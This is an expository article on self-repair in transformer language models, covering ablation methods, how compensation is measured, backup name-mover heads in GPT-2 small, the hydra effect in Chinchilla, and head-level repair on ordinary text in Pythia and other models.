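# Self-repair, backup heads and the hydra effect: does compensation after ablation show that transformers are not modular?

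## How a transformer's parts are removed and how compensation is measured

When researchers disable one part of a language model's neural network, later parts often change their output, and the network loses less than the disabled part was contributing. This behaviour is called self-repair. Researchers first found it while tracing how a small model, GPT-2 small, picks the right name to finish a sentence, and they have since found it in larger models and on ordinary text. It matters to anyone trying to understand a network by studying its parts, because the standard way to learn what a part does is to remove it and see what goes wrong.

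Self-repair also raises the question of whether a network's parts were separate to begin with. Roughly, a part is a module if it has its own function, which we can describe, and change or remove, without changing how the other parts work. By this definition, self-repair seems to be evidence against modularity, because removing one part changes how another behaves. But separate systems can also compensate for each other, as when a hospital generator starts after the mains fail. To tell which is the case in a transformer, we need to know what changes after a removal, and by how much.

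### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If one token's logit is one higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as likely, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) therefore centre the logits before measuring anything, by subtracting the average logit from each.

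*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a model sentences that stop just before a name. One begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next token should be "Mary", so the paper scores the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. For example, a head can read information at the position of "Mary" and write it at the position of the final "to". The MLP processes each position separately and consists of thousands of simple units called neurons. GPT-2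 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

This design is convenient to take apart because heads and MLPs add to the vector rather than overwrite it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes everything that happens in the network as reading from it and adding to it. Textbooks usually present an attention layer as concatenating its heads' results and multiplying by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own matrix and summing the products. The output of a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron is thus a separate term in the total, and anything with such a term counts as a component.

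Write $e$ for the vector that represents the token at the start, $a^l$ for the output of the attention heads in layer $l$, and $m^l$ for the output of its MLP. After the last layer, $L$, the residual stream at a given position is

$$z^L = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a^l + m^l).$$

The model then normalises this vector and converts it to logits. In the version McGrath and colleagues describe, normalising means dividing by $\sigma$, the root mean square of the vector's entries, and rescaling each entry by a learned amount (the matrix $G$). A last matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, produces the logits:

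$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma(z^L)}\Big(e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a^l + m^l)\Big)\, G\, W_U.$$

Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, changing one term rescales all the others. Researchers usually avoid this by holding $\sigma$ at its value from the original run. The remaining operations are multiplications by fixed matrices, so the logit of "Mary" becomes a sum over components, in which a component with output $c$ contributes $[c\,G\,W_U]_{\text{Mary}}/\sigma$. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this kind of accounting to measure how much each component writes to an answer. In a Qwen model, 14 heads account for half of the direct swing, and 46 account for 80%.

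Although the terms in this formula are separate, it does not show that the parts are modular. As John Hewitt explains in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, each later term is a nonlinear function of the terms before it. If you add a vector to the stream halfway up, the final state does not simply shift by that vector, because every layer above now has a different input and may give a different output. Hewitt adds that the state of any layered network can be written as a sum over its layers in this trivial sense, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on the rest. The formula shows what each part wrote in a given run, but not what it would have written in another run, such as one with a part ablated, where self-repair happens.

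Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* that some frontier models now keep several residual streams, with learned gates that set how much each layer reads from and writes to each stream. In the simplest of these designs, the outputs still add up, but each is weighted by a gate that depends on the contents of the streams. Removing a component could then change both later outputs and how strongly they are written, so a researcher measuring each component's share would have to hold the gates fixed along with $\sigma$. GPT-2 and Chinchilla, the models in the best-known self-repair experiments, have a single stream.

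### Taking a part out

Ablating a component means overwriting its output during a run and letting the rest of the network continue. The weights don't change, so every later component still computes the same function, but on a different input. Any component with its own term in the sum can be ablated, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the units it removes this way. Choosing what to replace the output with is harder than choosing a component to ablate.

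Zero ablation, the obvious choice, replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant. Suppose a head's output on an input $x$ is $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, removes only $\delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws this distinction but still uses zeros, as a deliberately harsh test of what happens with the heads completely off. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses zeros in its main experiments, but reruns them with averages because there is no reason to think zero is neutral.

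What mean ablation removes depends on which sentences the average is taken over. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built on the same templates as the originals but with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. After ablation, a head that normally writes "Mary" still passes on the information that a name belongs here, but not which name. Averaging over the original sentences would also have preserved the information that one of the names is repeated, which is true of all of them and which the model needs to rule out "John".

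Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output the same component gave on a different input. McGrath and colleagues used 15 other prompts for each ablation and averaged the resulting effects, rather than inserting one average output. They think resampling is the most principled choice because the network really produces every vector they insert, whereas a vector of zeros normally never occurs unless training included randomly switching parts off. However, the measured effect varies a good deal from one replacement prompt to the next.

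Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, the loss of information that the component carried, and spoofing, the arrival of wrong information in its place. Resampling can cause both. If a name-copying head's output from a sentence about Paul and Susan is inserted in the sentence about Mary and John, "Mary" is lost and "Paul" is added. To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson search for the constant that least harms the model's predictions and use that as the replacement. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the damage from removing the median component this way was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation.

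Those ratios are large enough to matter when measuring compensation. All three standard methods remove the same information about what the component would have written, so the extra damage must come from the replacement. A measurement of compensation therefore means little unless the method of removal is reported with it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) even treats zero, mean and resample ablation as uncalibrated points on one scale of intervention strength.

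### Direct, indirect and total effect

There is more than one way to measure how removing a component changes the score. McGrath and colleagues take their definitions from the study of causation, treating the network as a causal graph in which the input $u$ fixes every activation. They write $\text{do}(Z = z')$ for overwriting an activation $Z$ with the value $z'$. Let $Y$ be the score, in their case the centred logit of the token that the intact model ranks first. Let $z$ be the component's natural output, $M$ all the other activations, and $m(u)$ their values in the intact run.

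The total effect of an ablation is

$$TE = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z)).$$

The term after the minus sign is just the intact run, since setting $Z$ to its natural value changes nothing. To obtain the total effect, then, one overwrites the component, lets everything downstream respond, and compares the scores. The direct effect keeps everything else in place:

$$DE = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z', M = m(u))) - Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z)).$$

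Now the change can reach the output only through the component's own term in the sum. The indirect effect reverses the arrangement. The component keeps its natural output, and the other activations take the values $\tilde m$ that belong to the ablation:

$$IE = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z, M = \tilde m)) - Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z)).$$

The direct effect takes little computation. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) calculates it by subtracting the head's output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adding the replacement. With $\sigma$ held fixed, the result is the replacement's share of the logit minus the head's. Under zero ablation, this equals the head's share with the sign reversed. Under resampling, it is close to that value, because an output from an unrelated prompt rarely raises the logit of the token in question. Rushing and Nanda use "direct effect"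 for the share itself, which is positive when the head helps, and refer to the change in direct effect when they ablate.

Only a component that writes at the final position can have a direct effect on the next token. A head that writes at the second "John" can influence the answer only if a later head carries the information forward. Early components can therefore matter a great deal without having a direct effect. Measures of self-repair based on direct effects cover the components that write the answer, which Rushing and Nanda consider a strong limitation of their work.

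The meaning of "direct effect" also varies slightly between papers. Wang and colleagues measure it with path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. Their direct route to the logits can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads, so a head's direct effect includes its influence through the MLPs, which Rushing and Nanda exclude.

Direct and indirect effects also need not add up to the total effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) study a related split in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Researchers change the input, and the effect reaches the output either through a component or around it. These two effects sum to the total only if the downstream computation combines them additively. Otherwise there is a remainder, which reflects how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. This remainder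 is not always small. When they ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 medium by importance on the name task, once with the remainder included and once without, the two rankings correlated at only 0.15.

### Putting a number on self-repair

In a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, meaning the logit fell by less than the layer had been adding to it directly. They had expected, as most people would, that the total effect would be at least as large, because removing a component takes away what it wrote and may also break later components that used its output. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "Mary" and also supplies information that a later head uses to add another 0.3, removing the first head should lower the logit by 0.8.

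Rushing and Nanda turn this discrepancy into a measure:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect of the ablation, meaning the change in the logit of the correct next token when later components are free to respond. $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The head's direct effect has changed by about −0.5, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which offsets three fifths of the loss.

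Other outcomes for the same head show how to read the measure:

| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage: later components do worse without the head |
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the correct token scores higher without the head |

Rushing and Nanda read a negative self-repair value as breakage when the removed head had pushed toward the correct token. For heads that push against the correct token, the signs flip. If such a head contributes −0.5 to the logit, removing it should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.3, and the network has offset most of the expected change. A value of zero is also ambiguous, because one later component may have made up exactly what another lost.

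Overcorrection appears even in averages over many prompts. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) apply the same subtraction to groups of heads that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They first calculate the score the model would have if nothing else responded to the ablation, which they call the no-response baseline. Repair is the amount by which the actual score exceeds this baseline. They made the comparison in Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order, at the point where the baseline was 0.5 logits below the original score. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, so it scored slightly higher than before the ablation. The 12-billion-parameter model remained about 0.38 logits below its original score.

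Rushing and Nanda tried reporting repair as a percentage of what the head contributed, but found the averages unreliable. A given head has almost no direct effect on most tokens, and dividing by a number near zero gives enormous values that distort the average. They therefore look mainly at the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect is largest, and where they do quote percentages, they cap each one between 0 and 100. The resulting figures describe heads at their most active, and capping hides overcorrection, so these percentages are best treated as rough.

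Because the logit is a sum, any recovery after an ablation must come from changes in the other terms. Rushing and Nanda use this to split self-repair into the changes in direct effect of all later heads, the changes in direct effect of all later MLP layers, and a remainder due to the normalisation factor $\sigma$, which does not stay fixed in a real ablation. The split shows where the repair occurs but does not by itself explain it, because a new positive contribution and a weakened negative one can change the sum by the same amount. The 0.3 recovered in the example could come from a later head that wrote nothing before the ablation and adds 0.3 after it, or from a component that used to subtract 0.4 from the correct token's logit and now subtracts 0.1.

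## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while working out how GPT-2 small completes the sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The missing "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave", so they call the task indirect object identification. They wrote 15 templates and filled them with common first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56 logits, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for studies of this kind, no task in the field has been replicated more often.

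### From the repeated name to the answer

A model can solve the task by finding the names, ruling out the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this, and they call the set a circuit, meaning the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

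At each position, an attention head computes a query from the residual stream and compares it with a key that it computes from every position so far. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets, and the attention weights sum to one. The head then copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. One set of matrices controls where the head attends, and another controls what it copies.

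The circuit begins at the second "John". Three duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend from there to the first "John" and write its position. Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) get the same information indirectly. Two earlier heads, 2.2 and 4.11, write at "went" that the previous token was "John". The induction heads use this information to attend from the second "John" to "went", which also reveals the position of the first "John". The model therefore has two ways to detect that "John" is repeated, even before any heads are ablated.

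At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, with S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and fetch this information. Their output enters the queries of the heads that produce the answer and steers those heads' attention away from "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the outputs came from a sentence with the first two names swapped, the model preferred "John" to "Mary" by 0.99 logits. When they came from a sentence in which Mary does the giving, it preferred "John" by 3.16 logits, nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary" before.

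Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then produce the answer. From "to", they attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name to the output. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the output promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with below 20% for an average head.

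Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and guess that they make the model less confident, since confident mistakes greatly increase the training loss. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later found that 10.7 acts on all kinds of text, lowering the logit of a word that has already appeared when earlier layers predict it will come next.

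That makes 18 heads. The other eight are backup heads, and they came to light only when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers.

### Removing the name movers

Most types of head in the circuit had several members, so Wang and colleagues worried that they had missed some name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once to see what was left. The score fell by only 5%, even though these heads wrote most of the answer.

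Wang and colleagues then repeated their search for heads with a direct effect on the answer after ablating the name movers. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative heads had a weaker negative effect, and one of them, 10.7, had a small positive effect. Some S-inhibition heads also contributed directly. They set aside the heads that already had another role and kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%. They acknowledge that the cut-off was arbitrary, but report that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

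Later experiments have reproduced the result. When Gong and colleagues ablated the same three heads, the score on their prompts fell from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, so they were already active before the ablation and contributed more after it.

The backups' contribution could rise without the model depending on it, so Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run. Performance fell by a further 0.57 logits, which confirms that the backups' response matters, but this is only about half of the 1.11 logits they had added. Other components presumably made up some of the difference when the backups could not.

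The negative heads are one likely source of the self-repair. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) ablated whole groups of heads on eight sentence forms with 128 pairs of names. Removing the name movers alone lowered the score by about 0.30 logits on average. Removing the two negative heads raised the score by 2.27 logits in the intact model, but by only 0.44 after the name movers were removed. When the ablations used zeros instead of averages, the gain fell from 2.34 to about 0.65. Most of the negative heads' opposing effect therefore depended on the name movers' output. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the negative heads, counting only direct contributions.

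### What the eight backups do in the intact model

The eight heads have a common label because of what happens after the knockout. When Wang and colleagues examined them in the intact model, they found four different kinds of behaviour:

| Heads | Behaviour before the knockout |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it, much as name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
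| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and mainly copies that |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" |

It is unclear what head 9.7 writes. The paper's main text describes it as copying the subject of the clause, while the appendix describes it as writing negatively. The appendix's description fits better with the head's place on the list, because lowering the logit of the subject, "John", widens the gap in favour of "Mary".

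Head 11.2 is the oddest backup head. In the intact model, it mainly copies the wrong name. But when Wang and colleagues isolated the circuit and removed the name movers and backups one after another, removing 11.2 reduced performance by 0.42 logits, more than removing any other backup. A head that kept copying the wrong name could hardly have helped that much, so its behaviour probably depends on which other heads are present. Removing 9.0 or 11.9 in a similar test reduced performance by only 0.04 logits.

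### Testing whether the circuit is complete

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without including its backup heads. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by ablating every head outside it, and the circuit still reached 87% of the full model's score. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads came even closer, within 0.1 logits of the full model, so this test alone would not reveal the backups.

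Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either one works. A researcher who finds only one circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. The omission becomes apparent only when the researcher disables that circuit and the model still answers correctly, although under the researcher's explanation it should fail.

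They therefore added a test of completeness. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, $K$ a set of heads in the circuit, and $F$ the average score. The incompleteness for $K$ is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

the difference between the scores of circuit and model after both lose the heads in $K$. A complete circuit should have a small difference for every possible $K$. There are far too many sets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues chose them in three ways.

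"Interpretability in the Wild" tested each circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing their performance. One test removed random sets of heads, and the other removed whole classes, such as all the name movers. The 26-head circuit passed both tests, with small differences throughout. The smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads, failed both because the full model did much better than the circuit after the same removals. Including the backup heads corrected this mismatch.

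The third method searched for sets of heads that made the difference as large as possible. Starting from an empty set, Wang and colleagues repeatedly sampled a few heads and added the one that increased the difference most. This produced differences of up to 3.09 logits, almost as large as the model's original score, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. One set consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and head 2.2. None of the sets had an obvious interpretation.

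After $K$ is removed, the model differs from the circuit only because it still has the heads outside the circuit. The failure therefore shows that those heads matter a great deal after certain combinations of damage, even though they contribute little when the model is intact. The eight backups account for what happens when the name movers are knocked out as a group, but other heads can also affect the answer after damage.

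### How the name movers affect the backups

If the backups can copy names, why do they copy so little until the name movers are gone? McDougall and colleagues looked for the answer in the weights. Later heads compute their queries from the residual stream, so a name mover's output can change where they attend. To measure this influence, the researchers calculated

$$Q = E^\top W_{OV}^\top W_{QK}\, E,$$

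where $E$ contains the model's internal representation of each name near the start of the network, $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that controls what the name mover copies, and $W_{QK}$ is the matrix with which the later head matches queries to keys. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ shows how strongly the later head would attend to name $j$ if the name mover had just copied name $i$. The entries on the diagonal are the cases in which the two names are the same.

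McDougall and colleagues did this for 141 names and ranked each diagonal entry against the others in its column. The diagonal entries ranked high for the negative heads, so these heads attend more to a name that a name mover has copied, but low for the backups, so those attend less to it.

This explains the backups' response without a mechanism for detecting damage. In the intact model, the name movers copy "Mary", and their output reduces the backups' attention to that name. Ablating the name movers removes this effect, so the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy more of it. The calculation covers only the direct connection between two heads and ignores any components between them, but it agrees with the ablation results.

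The name movers may influence the backups through the part of their output that raises the logit of "Mary". Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, given by the unembedding matrix, and a head raises a token's logit by writing along that direction. In that case, the backups would in effect contribute less whenever "Mary" was already a likely answer.

The evidence suggests that most backup heads respond mainly to something other than the "Mary" direction. McDougall and colleagues split the change caused by ablation into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it, and fed each part separately into the later heads' queries. For most backups, removing the "Mary" direction made little difference to their response. In another experiment, they added the output of head 9.9 to the queries at different strengths. When they added only its "Mary" part, the negative heads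 attended more to the name as the strength increased, but the backups did not reliably attend less.

So the signal to the backups lies mostly outside the direction that raises the answer's logit. What it represents is unknown. The negative heads also respond partly to the perpendicular component, and head 10.7 responds slightly more to it than to the "Mary" direction. Tracking only the logits at each layer would miss much of the connection between these heads.

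The architecture also limits which heads can receive the signal. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot read each other's output. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, backups 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so they cannot respond to either one. They also cannot respond to 10.0, which is in a later layer. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the two name movers in layer 9 but not to 10.0, and only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to all three name movers.

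The outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7 are therefore identical with and without the name movers. Both heads made the list because Wang and colleagues selected heads by their direct effect after the knockout. That effect can change even when a head's output stays the same, because it passes through later MLPs and the final normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their own intervention could reach respond in proportion to its strength.

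### A role that heads can take on

Rushing and Nanda argue that the name "backup head" is misleading because it suggests a spare part used only after a failure. When they ran GPT-2 small on ordinary text, they found cases in which the backup heads moved names with nothing ablated. They conclude that these heads can move names in general but mostly don't on the Mary-and-John task, where earlier heads move the name first.

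Wang and colleagues had already seen something similar when they gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, so that it could predict the second half by copying from the first. Most of the name movers and backups raised the logit of the correct next token. These sequences had no grammar or indirect objects, so both groups seem to do a more general kind of copying, and the name task is one instance of it.

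Rushing and Nanda also tested the backups on the name task itself. When they replaced the backups' usual input with the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names. Before the name movers act, the residual stream must therefore already contain the information that a name is needed and which one, in a form that both groups of heads can use.

Giving a later head an earlier residual stream amounts to deleting everything that the layers in between wrote, including the name movers' output. The experiment is therefore a more drastic version of the original knockout and cannot show by itself which of the deleted outputs had been suppressing the backups, a limitation the paper partly acknowledges. But it does show that the backups can do the job without anything from those layers.

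Rushing and Nanda suggest a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers perform similar computations that could improve the current guess at the next token. Something early in the network writes a signal that a task needs doing. The first head able to do the task responds, and may also write a signal that the task is complete. If that head is ablated, the first signal remains and a later head responds to it instead.

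Some heads behave as if such a completion signal exists. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 to that head's own input and ran the head again. Its direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added more of the output. Other heads had a larger effect after receiving their own output, so this is not a general rule.

Not every head has a substitute. Rushing and Nanda report, though only from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. The S-inhibition heads are probably another exception. Without them, Wang and colleagues' circuit scored just 0.24. The full model's score stayed close to the circuit's when a whole class of heads was removed from both, so the full model presumably lost most of its score too. That should not have happened if every head had a deeper counterpart that could do the same work.

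It is also unclear why training would produce backups. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout can't be necessary for self-repair in general, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues note were trained without dropout. It may still have shaped these heads in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues also mention the possibility that the heads do somewhat different work across all text and only look redundant on one narrow task, since training is unlikely to favour exact duplicates. The variety among the eight backups fits this explanation well.

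This case alone supports only the conclusion that GPT-2 small has several heads with similar abilities at different depths, and that the earlier ones send a signal that reduces how much the later ones copy. A head can compensate only for the loss of heads in earlier layers, so 10.10 can respond to the loss of 9.9, but 9.9 has already run by the time 10.10 fails. The experiments do not show why training favoured this signal. Training may have favoured it because it protects the model against failures, or because it stops several heads from all copying the same name. In the second case, the repair is a side effect of removing the heads that send the signal.

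## The hydra effect in whole layers and in ordinary text

While working on a way to automate ablation studies, McGrath and colleagues came across behaviour like that of the backup heads in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters. This suggests that the backup heads were not just a quirk of one small model and one kind of sentence. When they ablated all the attention heads in one layer, those in a later layer often contributed more than before. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They concede that the name doesn't quite fit, because the model usually recovers less than it lost.

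### Ablating Chinchilla layer by layer

The prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt gives a subject and the start of a claim about it, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each of 1,209 prompts, McGrath and colleagues measured how much each attention layer and each MLP layer added to the logit of the model's top token at the last position. Then they ablated one layer by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured again to see how much each later layer's contribution changed.

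In one example, they ablated attention layer 18 of 32. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the top token than in the intact model, while the other later attention layers contributed almost exactly as much as before. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Both changes offset the loss, but only the change in layer 20 is the hydra effect in the strict sense.

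To see how common this was, McGrath and colleagues ablated every layer on every prompt and added up the changes downstream. For an ablation of the attention in layer $m$, the compensatory effect is

$$CE_m = \sum_{l>m} \Delta DE(a^l) + \sum_{l\geq m} \Delta DE(m^l),$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in a layer's direct contribution to the top token. The sum over MLPs starts at layer $m$ itself because each layer's MLP comes after its attention.

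If ablating a layer removed only what that layer wrote, the layer's total effect would closely track its direct effect. In Chinchilla, the two correlated poorly in all but the late layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, which is consistent with their mainly supplying information to later layers. The last layers' effects were almost entirely direct, because few layers remain after them to respond. Compensation was strongest in the layers in between, which already write a good deal to the answer and still have many layers after them. When one of these was ablated, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

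In the paper's results for layer 23, a straight line relating the layer's original contribution to the later layers' compensation accounted for 92% of the variance across prompts. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss was repaired. Compensation that always restored exactly a tenth of the loss would score 100%. The slope gives the share restored, which was below one for every layer after the 13th.

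Hardly any of the 92% came from attention layers contributing more, either, although McGrath and colleagues attribute it to the hydra effect. In their breakdown, changes in later attention layers made up much of the response when early layers were ablated. The MLPs' share grew as the ablated layer got deeper, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that lowered the top token's logit less than before.

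McGrath and colleagues also concluded that the layers are loosely coupled, since ablating one attention layer left most of the others unchanged. If this were true in general, it would favour the view that a transformer's parts are separable. But the observation comes from sample runs, which they describe as largely anecdotal, and it concerns only each layer's contribution to one token's logit. A layer can write something quite different into the residual stream without changing that contribution. They also point out that the responding layer might restore not only the logit but also the features that the ablated layer had provided for later layers to use. Those later layers would then look unaffected only because the repair had worked.

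Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten mathematical word problems, and measured how much the whole output of every later layer changed relative to its original size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, though both affected the model's prediction about equally.

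Layers in the second half of the network therefore seem more loosely coupled than those in the first half, which appear to build on one another's output. Loose coupling is compatible with the strong compensation at Chinchilla's layer 23, because a small change in a long vector can change one token's logit substantially.

### Two toy circuits with no total effect

When ablating a component changes nothing, the natural conclusion is that the component was doing nothing. McGrath and colleagues describe two toy circuits in which this conclusion would be wrong. In both, an early component copies the input $u$, so that $x = u$. The output $y$ is the sum of $x$ and whatever a later component adds:

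$$y = x + f(x, u).$$

Ablating the early component sets $x$ to zero. In the erasure circuit, the later component always subtracts what the early one wrote, so $f = -x$. In the self-repair circuit, the later component adds nothing when $x = u$ and adds $u$ otherwise.

| Circuit | State | $x$ | $f$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Intact | $u$ | $-u$ | 0 |
| Erasure | Ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
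| Self-repair | Intact | $u$ | 0 | $u$ |
| Self-repair | Ablated | 0 | $u$ | $u$ |

The ablation leaves $y$ unchanged in both circuits, so the total effect is zero. The later component's contribution also rises by $u$ in both, from $-u$ to 0 in one and from 0 to $u$ in the other. A measure that adds up downstream changes, such as the compensatory effect, therefore gives the same result for both.

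The straight-line relationship in Chinchilla doesn't distinguish between the two circuits either, because both would place the prompts on a line with a slope of one if $u$ varied from prompt to prompt. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, a deletion gives only a single point, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to its input.

But the circuits have very different implications for how a network is organised. To erase, the later component only has to read $x$ and write its opposite, so it contains no spare copy of the early component's function. To repair, it must have its own access to $u$ and be able to do the early component's job, and its output must depend on whether $x$ is already there.

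Complete erasure would also make the early component useless, so a real network is more likely to erase only part of what a component writes. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that subtracts $0.7x$, for a net gain of $0.3x$. If ablating the early component also reduces the later one's output to zero, the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the measured self-repair is $0.7x$.

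This requires the later component to respond to the early one. Two components can also oppose each other because a third component drives both, and Rushing and Nanda do not count this as erasure. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes heads that oppose each other but do not seem to respond to each other. In models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, some heads ("writers") raise the score of the correct answer and others ("cancellers") lower it. In one setting, removing the writers lowered the score by 0.25 nats, a unit on the same logarithmic scale as logits. Removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged.

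In every setting, the effect of removing both groups was within 0.09 nats of the sum of their separate effects. If the cancellers had been erasing the writers' output, removing the writers would have left them little to cancel, and the combined effect would have differed from the sum. Finding a head that lowers the correct answer is therefore not enough to show that a network will compensate.

### Single heads and ordinary text

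Factual prompts are a narrow sample of language, and removing a whole layer's attention is a large intervention. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated heads one at a time on The Pile, the large, mixed collection of text used to train the Pythia models. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for others, such as Llama-7B.

In Pythia-1B, they compared each head's average direct effect with the average change in the correct token's logit when they ablated the head. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 and Llama models, mostly among heads in later layers. It appeared even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer follows the heads and only the final normalisation can compensate.

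Repair was usually partial, so ablating a head still did some damage. This helps researchers who use ablation to find circuits. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter so much more than the rest that they usually still stand out when ablation understates their effects. Moderately important components are more of a problem, because if the network repairs some of them more than others, a researcher might include or leave out the wrong ones.

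Repair varies widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but on individual tokens it was often far smaller than the head's contribution and sometimes far larger, in which case the correct token scored higher without the head. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the contribution had no clear relationship to the effect of removing the head. This is surprising for 20.14, which often contributes a good deal, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that the network may compensate for its removal almost completely.

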